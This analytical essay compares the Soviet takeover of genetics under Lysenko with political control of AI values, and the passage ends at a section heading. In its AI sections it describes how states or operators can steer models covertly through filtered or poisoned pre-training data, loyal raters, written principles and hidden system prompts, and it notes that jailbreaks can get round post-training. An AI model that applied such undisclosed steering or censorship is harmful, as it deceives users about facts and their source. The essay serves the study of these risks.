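# What the state capture of science suggests about political control of AI values

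## How an AI system gets its values, and what it means for a state to capture a science

A state captures a science when it uses its power to decide what scientists may conclude, teach or study, instead of leaving this to the field's own tests and judgment. In the best-known case, the Soviet Union's Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences condemned genetics in August 1948 in favour of the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who believed that organisms inherit acquired traits (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019). Governments now also use licensing rules, purchasing terms and exclusion from contracts to try to influence the values that AI systems act on. Value specification means deciding which values, priorities and limits a system should act on, and putting them into it.

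No published work appears to compare captured science directly with political control of AI values. The closest, *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), takes its historical analogy from nuclear physics, which produced both power stations and the bomb. Writers who mention Lysenko tend to be discussing research funding, as Saey (2026) does in *Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science*. Any lesson for AI from the history of captured science is therefore an inference, and it depends on how a model gets its values.

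### Three stages

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce and act on language. Its values enter at several points, which Ball and Hackemann group into three: the choice of pre-training data, post-training, and controls at the time of use.

An invented case helps tell them apart. Suppose that in 1962 troops broke up a dock strike in a port named Varren. The government says the strikers fired first and nine people died. Survivors and foreign historians say the troops fired first and killed more than a hundred. A user asks a chatbot who fired first.

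In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from a very large body of text. Developers filter that text beforehand to remove duplicates, personal data, and adult or low-quality pages. Some filters are rules, such as lists of blocked sites and forbidden words. Others are classifiers, programs that score each document. Either kind can remove a topic. A rule that discards every page containing both "Varren" and "massacre" would leave the ministry's communiqués and little else, and a classifier could also remove pages that criticise the army without naming the port. A model trained on the remainder would give the government's account because it had learned no other. Rephrasing the question would not produce the survivors' version. The user would have to paste it in, or a developer would have to add it in later training.

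Some model owners have ambitions at this stage too. Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its model Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the corrected text, according to The Decoder in *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. His announcement is a statement of intent, which is weaker evidence than a finished model would be.

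A state can influence a model's pre-training data without any access to the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or circulated through an official app. They searched CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from the web, for documents that shared long passages with these articles, and found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official wording had spread to other sites before it entered the dataset.

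Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving a small open model, Llama 2 13b, extra pre-training on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

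The experiment only approximates commercial training, whose details companies keep private. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been unintentional, and there is less evidence of a deliberate campaign. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that Russia had "groomed" chatbots by flooding the web with disinformation. Its small analysis found little, and it attributed the chatbots' occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information. Still, a government could shape what foreign models learn about Varren by publishing its own account widely and keeping others offline, even if it did not have AI in mind.

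Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Other methods use written text instead of human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises answers against a list of principles, and the results guide further training. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. Developers call these texts constitutions or model specifications.

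At this stage the model still contains the survivors' account of Varren, but post-training can affect whether users see it. Raters picked by the developer for their loyalty would mark the account down. A written principle might require answers on national history to strengthen unity. The resulting model need not refuse the question. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) sorts state-aligned descriptions of photographs, including images of Tiananmen and Xinjiang, into open endorsement of the official line, substitution of milder words, and deflection. A user who asked about Varren might read of a "disturbance", or of the port's later prosperity. Post-training changes persist because they alter the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but they are shallower than the changes made in pre-training. Further training can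 undo them, and users can get round them with prompts known as jailbreaks.

Controls at the time of use do not change the model itself. A system prompt is instructions that the operator places before the user's message, often hidden from the user. Filters check the question or the answer and block what they flag. For Varren, one hidden instruction to treat the ministry's findings as settled might be enough, and the operator could add and remove it within a day. Filters can be easier to notice. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

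Such control takes little effort and can have unintended results. Changes to Grok's system prompt, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", apparently led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. All of this is steering, which means deliberately shifting a system's answers or conduct towards aims chosen by whoever controls it. It is undisclosed steering when users are not told about it and cannot easily find out.

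Ball and Hackemann rate the stages in words and give no money figures:

| | Pre-training filtering | Post-training | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights (parameters) | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
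| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The ratings apply to someone who works inside the developer or can give it orders. The media route needs no such access, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. It is also hard to tell from an answer alone which stage produced it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* links a model's region of origin to its training data, languages and moderation policies, and says that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. A one-sided answer about Varren could come from a censor's filter, a rater's sincere belief or a sparse archive.

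### The same methods in a censor's hands

Researchers use the word "alignment" for making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann point out that this definition doesn't specify whose intentions and values. Alignment methods work equally well for anyone's. The mechanism that withholds bomb-making instructions can also withhold information about a massacre, and improvements that make models harder to jailbreak also make their censorship harder to bypass. Ball and Hackemann therefore call alignment methods "dual-use". They distinguish censorship, which suppresses information, from manipulation, which distorts what users believe.

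Since all alignment suppresses or alters something, the argument needs a test for misuse. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see it and have no recourse. The first test gives fairly firm grounds for calling the Varren case misuse, because access to information is among those rights. The second is loose, because a company that quietly tuned its chatbot to favour its own products might meet it, and few people would consider that as serious as hiding a massacre.

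Ball and Hackemann also consider two opposing views. A libertarian could conclude that alignment research should stop, since nobody expects a word processor to check pamphlets for harmful content, and could welcome jailbreaks as insurance for freedom. They reply that badly aligned chatbots have already featured in reported suicides, and that the stakes rise as systems act with less supervision. Others may find the warning exaggerated, because a government can simply ban foreign models and because courts in liberal democracies protect speech. Ball and Hackemann answer this only in part. Legal protection depends on a strong rule of law, and in the United States the Constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship but might protect a private owner who manipulates a model.

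The dual use is clearest in written principles. Ball and Hackemann observe that a provider can rewrite a guideline more easily than it can collect new ratings, which suits a censor. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring AI in healthcare, argues in favour of written values because a clinician, regulator or user cannot challenge values that nobody has written down. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends largely on whether the developer publishes its principles and trains on the published version.

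### Whose values

None of these methods determines which values a developer should use. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that problem in 2004, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a chapter of *Superintelligence* in 2014. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated the normative task of deciding which values and principles a system should follow from the technical task of getting it to follow them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction.

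*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers can use current technology to train a model to share the values of a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist, a devout traditionalist or "a single-party state cadre". It proposes fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for pluralism beyond them. The accuracy and honesty standards would help the user who asks about Varren, but the lawfulness standard might not if the law prescribes the ministry's account.

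*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also asks what gives anyone the right to set and enforce an AI system's values, and whether the people who live under the system accept that authority. These questions remain even if the values are good. A government that voters can remove has a more plausible claim to that right than a company does. This is the strongest argument for political control of AI values, and a definition of capture has to allow for legitimate political control.

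### What counts as capture

*"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) is the fullest comparison of the historical cases, from revolutionary France to Maoist China. Its title term covers attempts by a state, or by forces within it, to go beyond using science and remake its content and institutions in an ideologically acceptable form. The authorities often purged unacceptable scientists and institutions, recruited acceptable ones, trained a new generation, and expected the new science to follow, which it seldom did in full. Gordin and colleagues insist that total and systematic control "never happened, indeed never came close". Capture is a matter of degree and has to be judged field by field, since even Lysenkoism did not spread from plant breeding and genetics to other sciences.

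Capture concerns what a field may hold to be true, so the persecution of scientists is a separate matter. The French revolutionaries guillotined the chemist Antoine Lavoisier for his part in collecting the old regime's taxes, not for his chemistry.

Ordinary funding priorities do not meet that description. A government may spend more on cancer than on astronomy without deciding what either field will find. British law addresses this distinction through the Haldane principle. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. Ministers must have regard to it when they fund the research councils. In *Warning Signs*, the historian James Andrews says the danger begins when officials go beyond administering funds and constrain peer review because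 they have already decided which theories are valid.

In July 2026, Saey described proposed US federal rules that would give political appointees a large say in how science gets done. These rules are a borderline case of capture. Elected officials can fairly argue that public money should come with public direction. The rules would amount to capture if appointees used them to overrule reviewers on which findings or theories are sound, but not if appointees only chose among fields.

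Safety regulation and research ethics rules also restrict scientists, sometimes severely. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2020) addressed such limits in a general comment on science. Under the treaty it interprets, limits must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right they restrict, and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society, according to the Global Campus of Human Rights' *A Very Short Introduction to General Comment No. 25*. Scientists remain free from undue influence and able to set up autonomous research institutions, according to *New CESCR General Comment 25 Analyzes Right to Scientific Progress*. A ban on teaching genetics rules out a scientific conclusion, whereas a rule against experimenting on people without their consent rules out only a method.

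### The means a state has

In most of the histories, control of appointments comes first. Andrews notes that the Communist Party in the Soviet Union controlled higher degrees, promotions and scientific publishing, and so controlled who counted as an expert. The counterpart in AI would be influence over who writes a model's specification or who rates its answers.

Money can be a gentler means of control. The Bolsheviks offered members of the old Imperial Academy prestige, equipment and funding to win their help. A government that buys AI systems can use its purchases in a similar way, and the White House defends doing so in the 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It argues that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas.

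A binding doctrine gives officials a text to judge work against. Dialectical materialism was the official philosophy of Soviet science, and Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". By controlling information, officials also determine what people have to work with. During the Cultural Revolution, the Chinese authorities kept some physicists from presenting their particle theory at an international meeting in Beijing, even though the theory had grown out of Mao's own remarks on the divisibility of matter. In AI, state-controlled information gets into the training data, as the Chinese news articles did.

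In the cases that Gordin and colleagues studied, punishments ranged from dismissal to forced labour and death. A state has milder tools against an AI company, chiefly the power to shut it out of a market. The state usually also needs the company's cooperation, because few governments build leading models themselves. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* accordingly defines censorship as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out.

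Often the state does not have to act. Some scientists applied what they took to be the official ideology to their own work, and others described ordinary research in its language for protection. Ball and Hackemann expect something similar from AI developers, because a company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to apply that market's rules to all its users than to maintain a separate model for each country.

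## How Soviet genetics was taken over, 1929 to 1948

### A strong science and a farm crisis

Soviet genetics grew quickly in the 1920s, largely because the state paid for it. The Bolsheviks hoped that better crops would end the country's recurring famines, and Lenin backed the research. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, his former student Nikolai Vavilov was in charge of 400 research stations with about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Vavilov collected seeds in some 50 countries to give breeders a wide range of material. Foreign geneticists came to work in the Soviet Union, and Soviet geneticists worked in the United States and Germany.

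In 1929 the government founded the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL) and made Vavilov its president. VASKhNIL directed farm research and was separate from the older USSR Academy of Sciences, where Vavilov later headed an Institute of Genetics. He also ran the country's main plant-breeding institute, in Leningrad. These posts gave genetics money and a capable leader. They probably made the field easier to capture too, because anyone who took them over would control most of its jobs and research stations.

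In the 1920s the Soviet government employed many non-communist experts, whom it called "bourgeois specialists", and put up with their politics because it needed their skills. Vavilov's generation depended on this arrangement, which the historian Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, describes as a pact that the regime broke in 1928. The authorities now wanted specialists from worker and peasant families. In the same years Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms. Agriculture fell into crisis, people went hungry, and officials demanded quick remedies.

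### Lysenko's promise

Trofim Lysenko met both demands. He was a peasant's son from Ukraine who had studied agronomy by correspondence. From 1925 he worked at a remote station in Azerbaijan, researching how temperature affects crop growth. Farmers normally sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will form grain, but a hard frost can kill the young plants. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. He called the technique vernalization and said it would greatly increase yields.

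The effect of cold on the plant was real, and researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied it, but none of them had found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the treated plants passed the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false. In November 1929 four Soviet specialists wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored the warning and in 1931 ordered the immediate use of vernalization.

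Much of Lysenko's early support came from officials in Ukraine, whose commissar for agriculture promoted vernalization as a miracle technique. Lukas Joos argues that newspapers were only repeating the views of these officials, who had their own motives for favouring Lysenko (in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017). Historians used to think that the press had made him famous.

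The geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years. Lysenko then promised them in two to three, which the geneticists could not match. He soon reported successes, many of them imaginary. Borinskaya and colleagues write that standard trials did not confirm his claims, but he rejected statistics and met each failure with a new promise.

Lysenko had some help from the scientists he later attacked. Vavilov praised Lysenko's vernalization experiments at an international genetics congress in 1932, because the technique could make different strains flower at the same time, which let breeders cross them. In a review of work on the affair, the historian of science Roll-Hansen (2013) argues that Lysenko had made small but genuine contributions to plant physiology, and that his career could not have started without them. Vavilov doubted Lysenko's ideas on heredity from the start but hesitated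 to criticise them in public. He expected proper experiments to eventually convince even the political leaders. After the famine of 1932–33, the Soviet commissar for agriculture told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took a lot of labour and could do harm by reducing the share of seeds that sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failures. That explanation appealed to Stalin, who had begun his policies of terror, and it made criticism of a farming technique look like sabotage.

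Lysenko was also turning his technique into a general theory, with the help of the Marxist philosopher Isaak Prezent. They called it Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a well-known fruit breeder who died in 1935. His ideas had little to do with theirs. Geneticists held that organisms inherit genes, material units on the chromosomes that do not change to suit an organism's living conditions. Lysenko and Prezent denied that genes exist. They taught that a plant's surroundings could reshape its heredity, so a breeder could "retrain" it, and that a grafted branch could take on hereditary traits from the stock and pass them to its seedlings. They presented this as "Soviet creative Darwinism", which helped them because Darwinism already had a place in official ideology.

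### Debate and terror

At a week-long VASKhNIL session in December 1936, leading geneticists criticised Lysenko's theory and experimental methods in detail. His side called genetics foreign, bourgeois and fascist, and pointed to its historical links with eugenics. The geneticists replied partly in the same political language, arguing that their theory was properly materialist. VASKhNIL afterwards gave genetics considerable new funds. But the dispute had damaged the field's standing with the party, and the Politburo, the party's highest office, postponed an international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937. The congress moved to Edinburgh.

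The party's philosophers judged a second debate in October 1939. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany that August, so Lysenko stopped calling genetics fascist and the geneticists said less about the antifascism of their British and American colleagues, though the biology at issue had not changed. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, the party officials rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative power against opponents but endorsed his view that genetics was impractical.

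He had gained that power during the Great Purge of 1936 to 1938. In April 1937 he complained that VASKhNIL's leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot VASKhNIL's president, A. I. Muralov, who had succeeded Vavilov, and both of Muralov's deputies. In all it shot 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians on false charges. Lysenko became president in 1938. The order of events does not prove that his complaint caused these deaths, since the purge killed people throughout the country. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists it killed.

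The evidence is stronger in Vavilov's case. In June 1939 Prezent and Lysenko complained to the head of the government, Viacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet public statements and trying to give the impression that the country persecuted science. Borinskaya and colleagues say that the complaint prompted his arrest. The police arrested him in August 1940, and a court sentenced him to death in July 1941, according to Memorial University's *History of Soviet Genetics*. He starved to death in prison in January 1943.

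Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides, took over the institute in Leningrad and dismissed almost all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of its leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and another twelve spent many years in prison or exile.

By the end of 1940, Lysenko and his allies ran nearly all the main research centres in genetics and plant breeding. But schools and universities still taught genetics, his opponents still ran a few laboratories, and biologists continued to criticise him until 1948.

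### The geneticists' comeback and the Cold War

After the Second World War the geneticists tried to regain the influence they had lost. Anton Zhebrak, a geneticist with a post in the party's propaganda department, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. Those colleagues published more than a dozen critical reviews and articles. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books so that his colleagues could judge it. The criticism from abroad made an impression on Soviet officials. The USSR Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin over Lysenko's objections and planned a new genetics institute for him.

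In the summer of 1947 the Soviet Union turned from cooperating with its wartime allies to confronting them, and the geneticists' foreign friendships became a liability. Lysenko and his supporters used them to discredit Zhebrak and Dubinin. Another famine had killed about 2 million people, and the government again needed both a remedy and someone to blame. Late in 1946 Stalin had personally given Lysenko 200 grams of seed of branching wheat, a type with several ears on one stalk. Lysenko promised him that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, compared with 700 to 800 for ordinary wheat.

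On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin to report on the wheat and ask for administrative measures against genetics in research and teaching. Stalin replied four days later that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology and promised the party's support. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude from this background that Lysenko was certain to win.

In April 1948 Iurii Zhdanov, the young head of the propaganda department's science section, gave a lecture to party propagandists in which he partly sided with Lysenko's critics. He said both schools had achievements, but Lysenko had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches. Lysenko, who had not been invited, listened in secret. He then wrote to Stalin as a loyal scientist outside the party, asking whether the party had lost trust in him, and in another letter he offered to resign as president of VASKhNIL (Kojevnikov 1998,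 *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*).

Stalin told the Politburo in June that he was dissatisfied with the lecture. Zhdanov received a severe reprimand, even though his father, Andrei Zhdanov, was the Politburo member responsible for ideology. On 15 July the Politburo agreed to appoint some of Lysenko's supporters to VASKhNIL and to let Lysenko address the academy on the situation in Soviet biology.

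### The session of August 1948

Stalin reviewed and edited the speech. Lysenko prepared the meeting quickly and in secret, because the USSR Academy of Sciences could also claim the right to judge theoretical biology and might have interfered. The session opened in Moscow on 31 July with about 700 people attending, including researchers, agronomists, economists and farm machinery operators. Most of Lysenko's opponents outside VASKhNIL did not know about the session. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport heard about it by chance at the last moment and had some trouble getting into the building.

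Lysenko's speech took up the first day. He divided biology into two camps with opposed political ideologies. He called those who accepted the inheritance of acquired traits materialists, and those who believed in a special substance of heredity reactionary idealists. He complained that universities taught the second view and neglected Michurin. The next day the participants toured his experimental station to see the branching wheat.

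Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. They did not dispute the achievements of Michurinist farming and asked mainly for the freedom to continue their own research. Zhebrak and Sos Alikhanian warned that a ban would damage agriculture. Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had developed. Rapoport argued that Lysenko's theory, not genetics, contradicted natural selection. He also predicted that biologists would soon understand the nature of genes and that this would bring great practical benefits.

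The botanist Petr Zhukovskii asked for another discussion, to be held freely and in a different place. One of Lysenko's supporters replied that discussion had ended with the 1939 meeting and that the geneticists had since engaged in factionalism, a serious charge in a party that banned factions. Almost all the 48 remaining speakers praised Lysenko, among them 15 of the 35 newly appointed academicians.

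Some participants still believed that the party would not decide a scientific question. *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, printed Lysenko's speech on 4 August, and on 7 August, the last day of the session, it printed a letter of repentance from Iurii Zhdanov. Lysenko then told the participants that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". Three of the eight defenders recanted at once, and all the others except Rapoport did so later. The party expelled Rapoport, which people considered a heavier punishment than losing a job, and he could not return to science for ten years.

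Kojevnikov believes the announcement came so late because Lysenko first had to show that he could control the field and win a majority. The party's conduct in July supports this explanation. Two Politburo members had signed a draft resolution on biology, but the party did not issue it and left the decision to a meeting of scientists.

### Dismissals and destroyed textbooks

On 9 August the Central Committee's Secretariat began to intervene in the main colleges of agronomy and biology. It replaced the director of Moscow's agricultural academy, who had defended his colleagues at the session, with a supporter of Lysenko. Prezent became head of the biology faculty at Moscow State University. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought the Michurinists or failed to educate students in their doctrine. The authorities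 withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, and also destroyed mutant strains that geneticists had kept for research.

Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. He estimated that several thousand people in total were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. The mycologist Konstantin Murashinskii refused to accept the session's results, faced a charge of fascism and killed himself. The plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, who had criticised Lysenko in print, also killed himself.

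The USSR Academy of Sciences held its own meeting on 24–26 August under its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai Vavilov's brother. Sergei declared Lysenko's ideas scientifically correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology", but in his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful". In return for this public support, the authorities let him remove the geneticists himself, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

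When the head of the Academy's biology division would not repent convincingly, Vavilov proposed replacing him with Aleksandr Oparin. Borinskaya and colleagues call Oparin a supporter of Lysenko. In *President of Stalin's Academy*, Kojevnikov calls him a more neutral choice than Lysenko, the obvious candidate. Both descriptions may be accurate, which would mean Vavilov had so little room to choose that even his more neutral candidate supported Lysenko.

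The campaign spread to other sciences. In 1950 official sessions on physiology, cytology and microbiology condemned important achievements in biology and praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells emerge from living matter without structure. Cybernetics, mathematical logic, sociology, economics and parts of chemistry came under threat. Physics did too, but it escaped a similar session because of its military importance. Almost all the socialist countries required schools to teach Michurinist biology.

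### Breeders who complied in name only

Some plant breeders kept using genetics and gave Lysenko the credit. Pavel Luk'ianenko, another former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to develop a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session he said that his work rested on Michurinist agrobiology, but the details of his talk showed that he relied on Vavilov's methods. He later developed successful short-stemmed wheats while Lysenko was still in power. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take this as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less comprehensive than historians had thought.

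Eichfeld also understood what genetics had done for breeding, and he too told the session that he used Lysenko's methods. His case is harder to excuse, because he had replaced Vavilov as head of the institute and then dismissed Vavilov's staff. The two men's public statements sounded alike, so an outsider could not easily have told who was protecting good research and who was protecting his career.

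A breeder could comply in this way because officials cared mostly about the seed he delivered. People who taught genetics did not have this protection, because they had to teach the doctrine itself. Sergei Chetverikov, who headed a genetics department in Gorky, resigned and said that no geneticist would believe him if he renounced genetics.

False compliance allowed useful research to continue, but it also meant that good wheat was recorded as a success for Lysenko's methods. This misplaced credit is well documented. Ministers who relied on such reports would have had less reason to doubt him, although this is an inference.

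### The claim that Lysenko caused famines

Lysenko was not responsible for the famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people, though popular accounts sometimes blame him for millions of famine deaths. The famine followed the forced collectivisation of farms and the state's seizure of grain, and drought and crop failures made it worse. Historians disagree about how much weight to give the weather. Borinskaya and colleagues, who judge Lysenko severely, do not list vernalization among the causes. At the time, Lysenko headed a laboratory in Odessa and had no control over national farm policy. The famine helped his career because it made officials more willing to believe in quick remedies.

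The ban on genetics cannot explain the postwar famine either, because the famine came first. Lysenko had by then led VASKhNIL for about eight years, so his methods may have contributed to poor harvests, but the war had also devastated the countryside. *Stamping Out Science, 1948*, an article by Catherine Offord in *The Scientist*, links his ideas to China's famine of 1959–61. This is more plausible, since China had adopted some of his teaching, but his ideas would be one cause alongside China's collectivisation and grain seizures. There is better evidence that he made farms spend years on techniques that did not work and held back breeding research that did.

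### Why the state backed Lysenko

The most familiar explanation is ideology. Borinskaya and colleagues link the August session to Stalin's attempts to control science and subordinate it to ideology. Stalin believed that acquired traits could be inherited, and they think the theory suited his plans to transform nature and people.

Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), the classic Western history, found no real link between Lysenko's theory of heredity and communist views of human society. Stalin's edits to Lysenko's 1948 speech also count against a simple ideological explanation. Kojevnikov, citing the historian Kirill Rossianov's study of the edited manuscript, notes that Lysenko's draft contained a good deal of class rhetoric and that Stalin had to correct its political line. Class struggle had become a marginal theme in Soviet ideology by the late 1940s, so Lysenko's Marxism was more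 old-fashioned than Stalin's.

Roll-Hansen puts more weight on the demand for quick results. Soviet science policy followed what he calls the "practice criterion of truth", under which a theory was true if it brought economic and social success. Politicians judged that success over short periods. In his view, decades of this policy had worn down scientists' independent judgment, and Stalin's will alone could not have produced the decision of 1948. His account explains Lysenko's rise in the early 1930s very well. It explains 1948 less well, since vernalization had been a known failure for thirteen years, unless one adds that each new promise, such as the branching wheat, gave Lysenko more time to show results. Joravsky's later work brings the two explanations closer, because he treated the insistence on practicality as part of Stalinist ideology.

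The Cold War explains the timing better. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, the geneticists were gaining ground until the summer of 1947, when the break with the West turned their ties to Western scientists, until then their strongest asset, into evidence of disloyalty. But Lysenko already controlled most of the field's institutions by 1940, so the Cold War can explain only the final step of the takeover.

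Other historians look at the scientists themselves. Krementsov's earlier book *Stalinist Science*, as Spinuzzi (2017) summarises it, describes how the centralised system of the 1930s made scientists in the same field compete for resources, and how politics made the competition more brutal. Kojevnikov goes further, arguing that scientists put many of their quarrels into political language and took them to the politicians. In his account, the party had passed on to the sciences its own rituals for settling disputes. One was an open disputation on a question the authorities had not yet decided. Another was "criticism and self-criticism", in which subordinates could attack a superior, who had to confess his faults and was not allowed to defend himself. A third was the party congress, which ended a dispute with a vote, after which further argument was forbidden. Lysenko did badly in the disputations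 of 1947 and early 1948, so he staged the August session as a congress.

Kojevnikov's best evidence comes from outside biology. Biology was only one of five great ideological successes that the party claimed in scholarship between 1947 and 1951. In linguistics, Stalin rejected Nikolai Marr's anti-Western theory in 1950 in favour of a conventional approach that linguists accepted internationally. If the party had simply wanted to impose a distinctively Soviet science, Marr's followers should have won. Kojevnikov therefore objects to Krementsov's view that party agencies wanted complete control over scientists, saying it generalises from biology alone.

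The objection is only partly convincing. A party that decides which theory of language may prevail has captured linguistics, even if the theory it chooses is sound. Kojevnikov also argues that the outcomes of these contests were often open, but Stalin's letter of October 1947 suggests that Stalin had made up his mind about biology nine months before the session. Iurii Zhdanov's lecture is better evidence for Kojevnikov's view, because it shows that even the party official in charge of science could misjudge what the leadership wanted.

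The explanations are compatible if they apply to different years. The demand for quick results brought Lysenko to prominence, the purge removed many of the people who stood in his way, and the Cold War gave him the occasion to complete the takeover. Scientists were rivals throughout, as they are in every country, but this rivalry was so destructive because one side could appeal to a government that was willing to shoot, imprison or dismiss the other.

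## How Soviet physics escaped and genetics returned, 1949 to 1965

### The physics meeting planned for March 1949

The August 1948 session gave people in other sciences an example to copy, and physicists were already divided. Those in the USSR Academy of Sciences and those at Moscow University had competed for years over posts and money. In 1944 the university's physics department refused to elect Igor Tamm, a later Nobel laureate, to the chair of theoretical physics that he had organised, and chose Anatolii Vlasov instead. Academicians protested to the minister and in 1946 got a dean and a professor they preferred, but neither kept the post for a year. The university physicists complained that the academicians monopolised journals and resources, and the academicians replied that the university was protecting poor science.

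The university side could also use philosophy. Official Soviet philosophy was materialist. It held that matter exists independently of any mind, and the party treated the opposite view, idealism, as reactionary. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics exposed the theory to this charge. His principle of complementarity held that an experiment that reveals one property of a particle, such as its position, rules out an exact measurement of another, such as its momentum. Hostile philosophers thought this made reality depend on the observer. Early in 1948 Moisei Markov, a physicist at the Academy, published a materialist defence of complementarity, with an introduction by the Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov. The philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov attacked it as idealist.

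In November 1948 the ministry of higher education drafted a letter asking the party leadership to allow a national conference on idealism in physics. Vavilov signed the letter with the minister and added that the Academy's physicists and mathematicians would take part. Kojevnikov sees Vavilov's involvement as a precaution, because Lysenko had won in August by fixing the result before the Academy of Sciences could react. The Central Committee's Secretariat set the conference for 21–26 March 1949.

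An organising committee rehearsed the conference for three months, in 41 long sessions. The university physicists and their allies attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. They wanted a discussion on the level of the August session, and they searched physics books and lectures for signs of idealism. A campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jewish, peaked in *Pravda* on 28 January, and the committee took up the theme. The committee's main targets were influential academicians, again mostly Jewish. Iakov Frenkel had to answer for his 1931 criticisms of dialectical materialism, and the committee told him and Markov to rewrite their speeches as self-criticism.

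By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall, printed invitations, allotted places to 600 participants and drafted a resolution. The draft accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of servility towards the West, Petr Kapitsa of cosmopolitanism, and Frenkel and Markov of spreading idealist interpretations. It also called for new editorial boards and for more graduate students and research money at the universities. But it would not have banned relativity or quantum mechanics, and nobody on the committee had accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. Kojevnikov concludes that the meeting would have changed who ran Soviet physics but not its theories.

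The date passed without a meeting. On 2 April the minister proposed 10 May instead, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of the propaganda department, Dmitrii Shepilov, advised the Secretariat to postpone the meeting because the organisers had not prepared properly. He named no new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion. In October an official filed the minister's later proposals on physics with a note that the Secretariat had cancelled the meeting.

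### Did the atomic bomb save physics?

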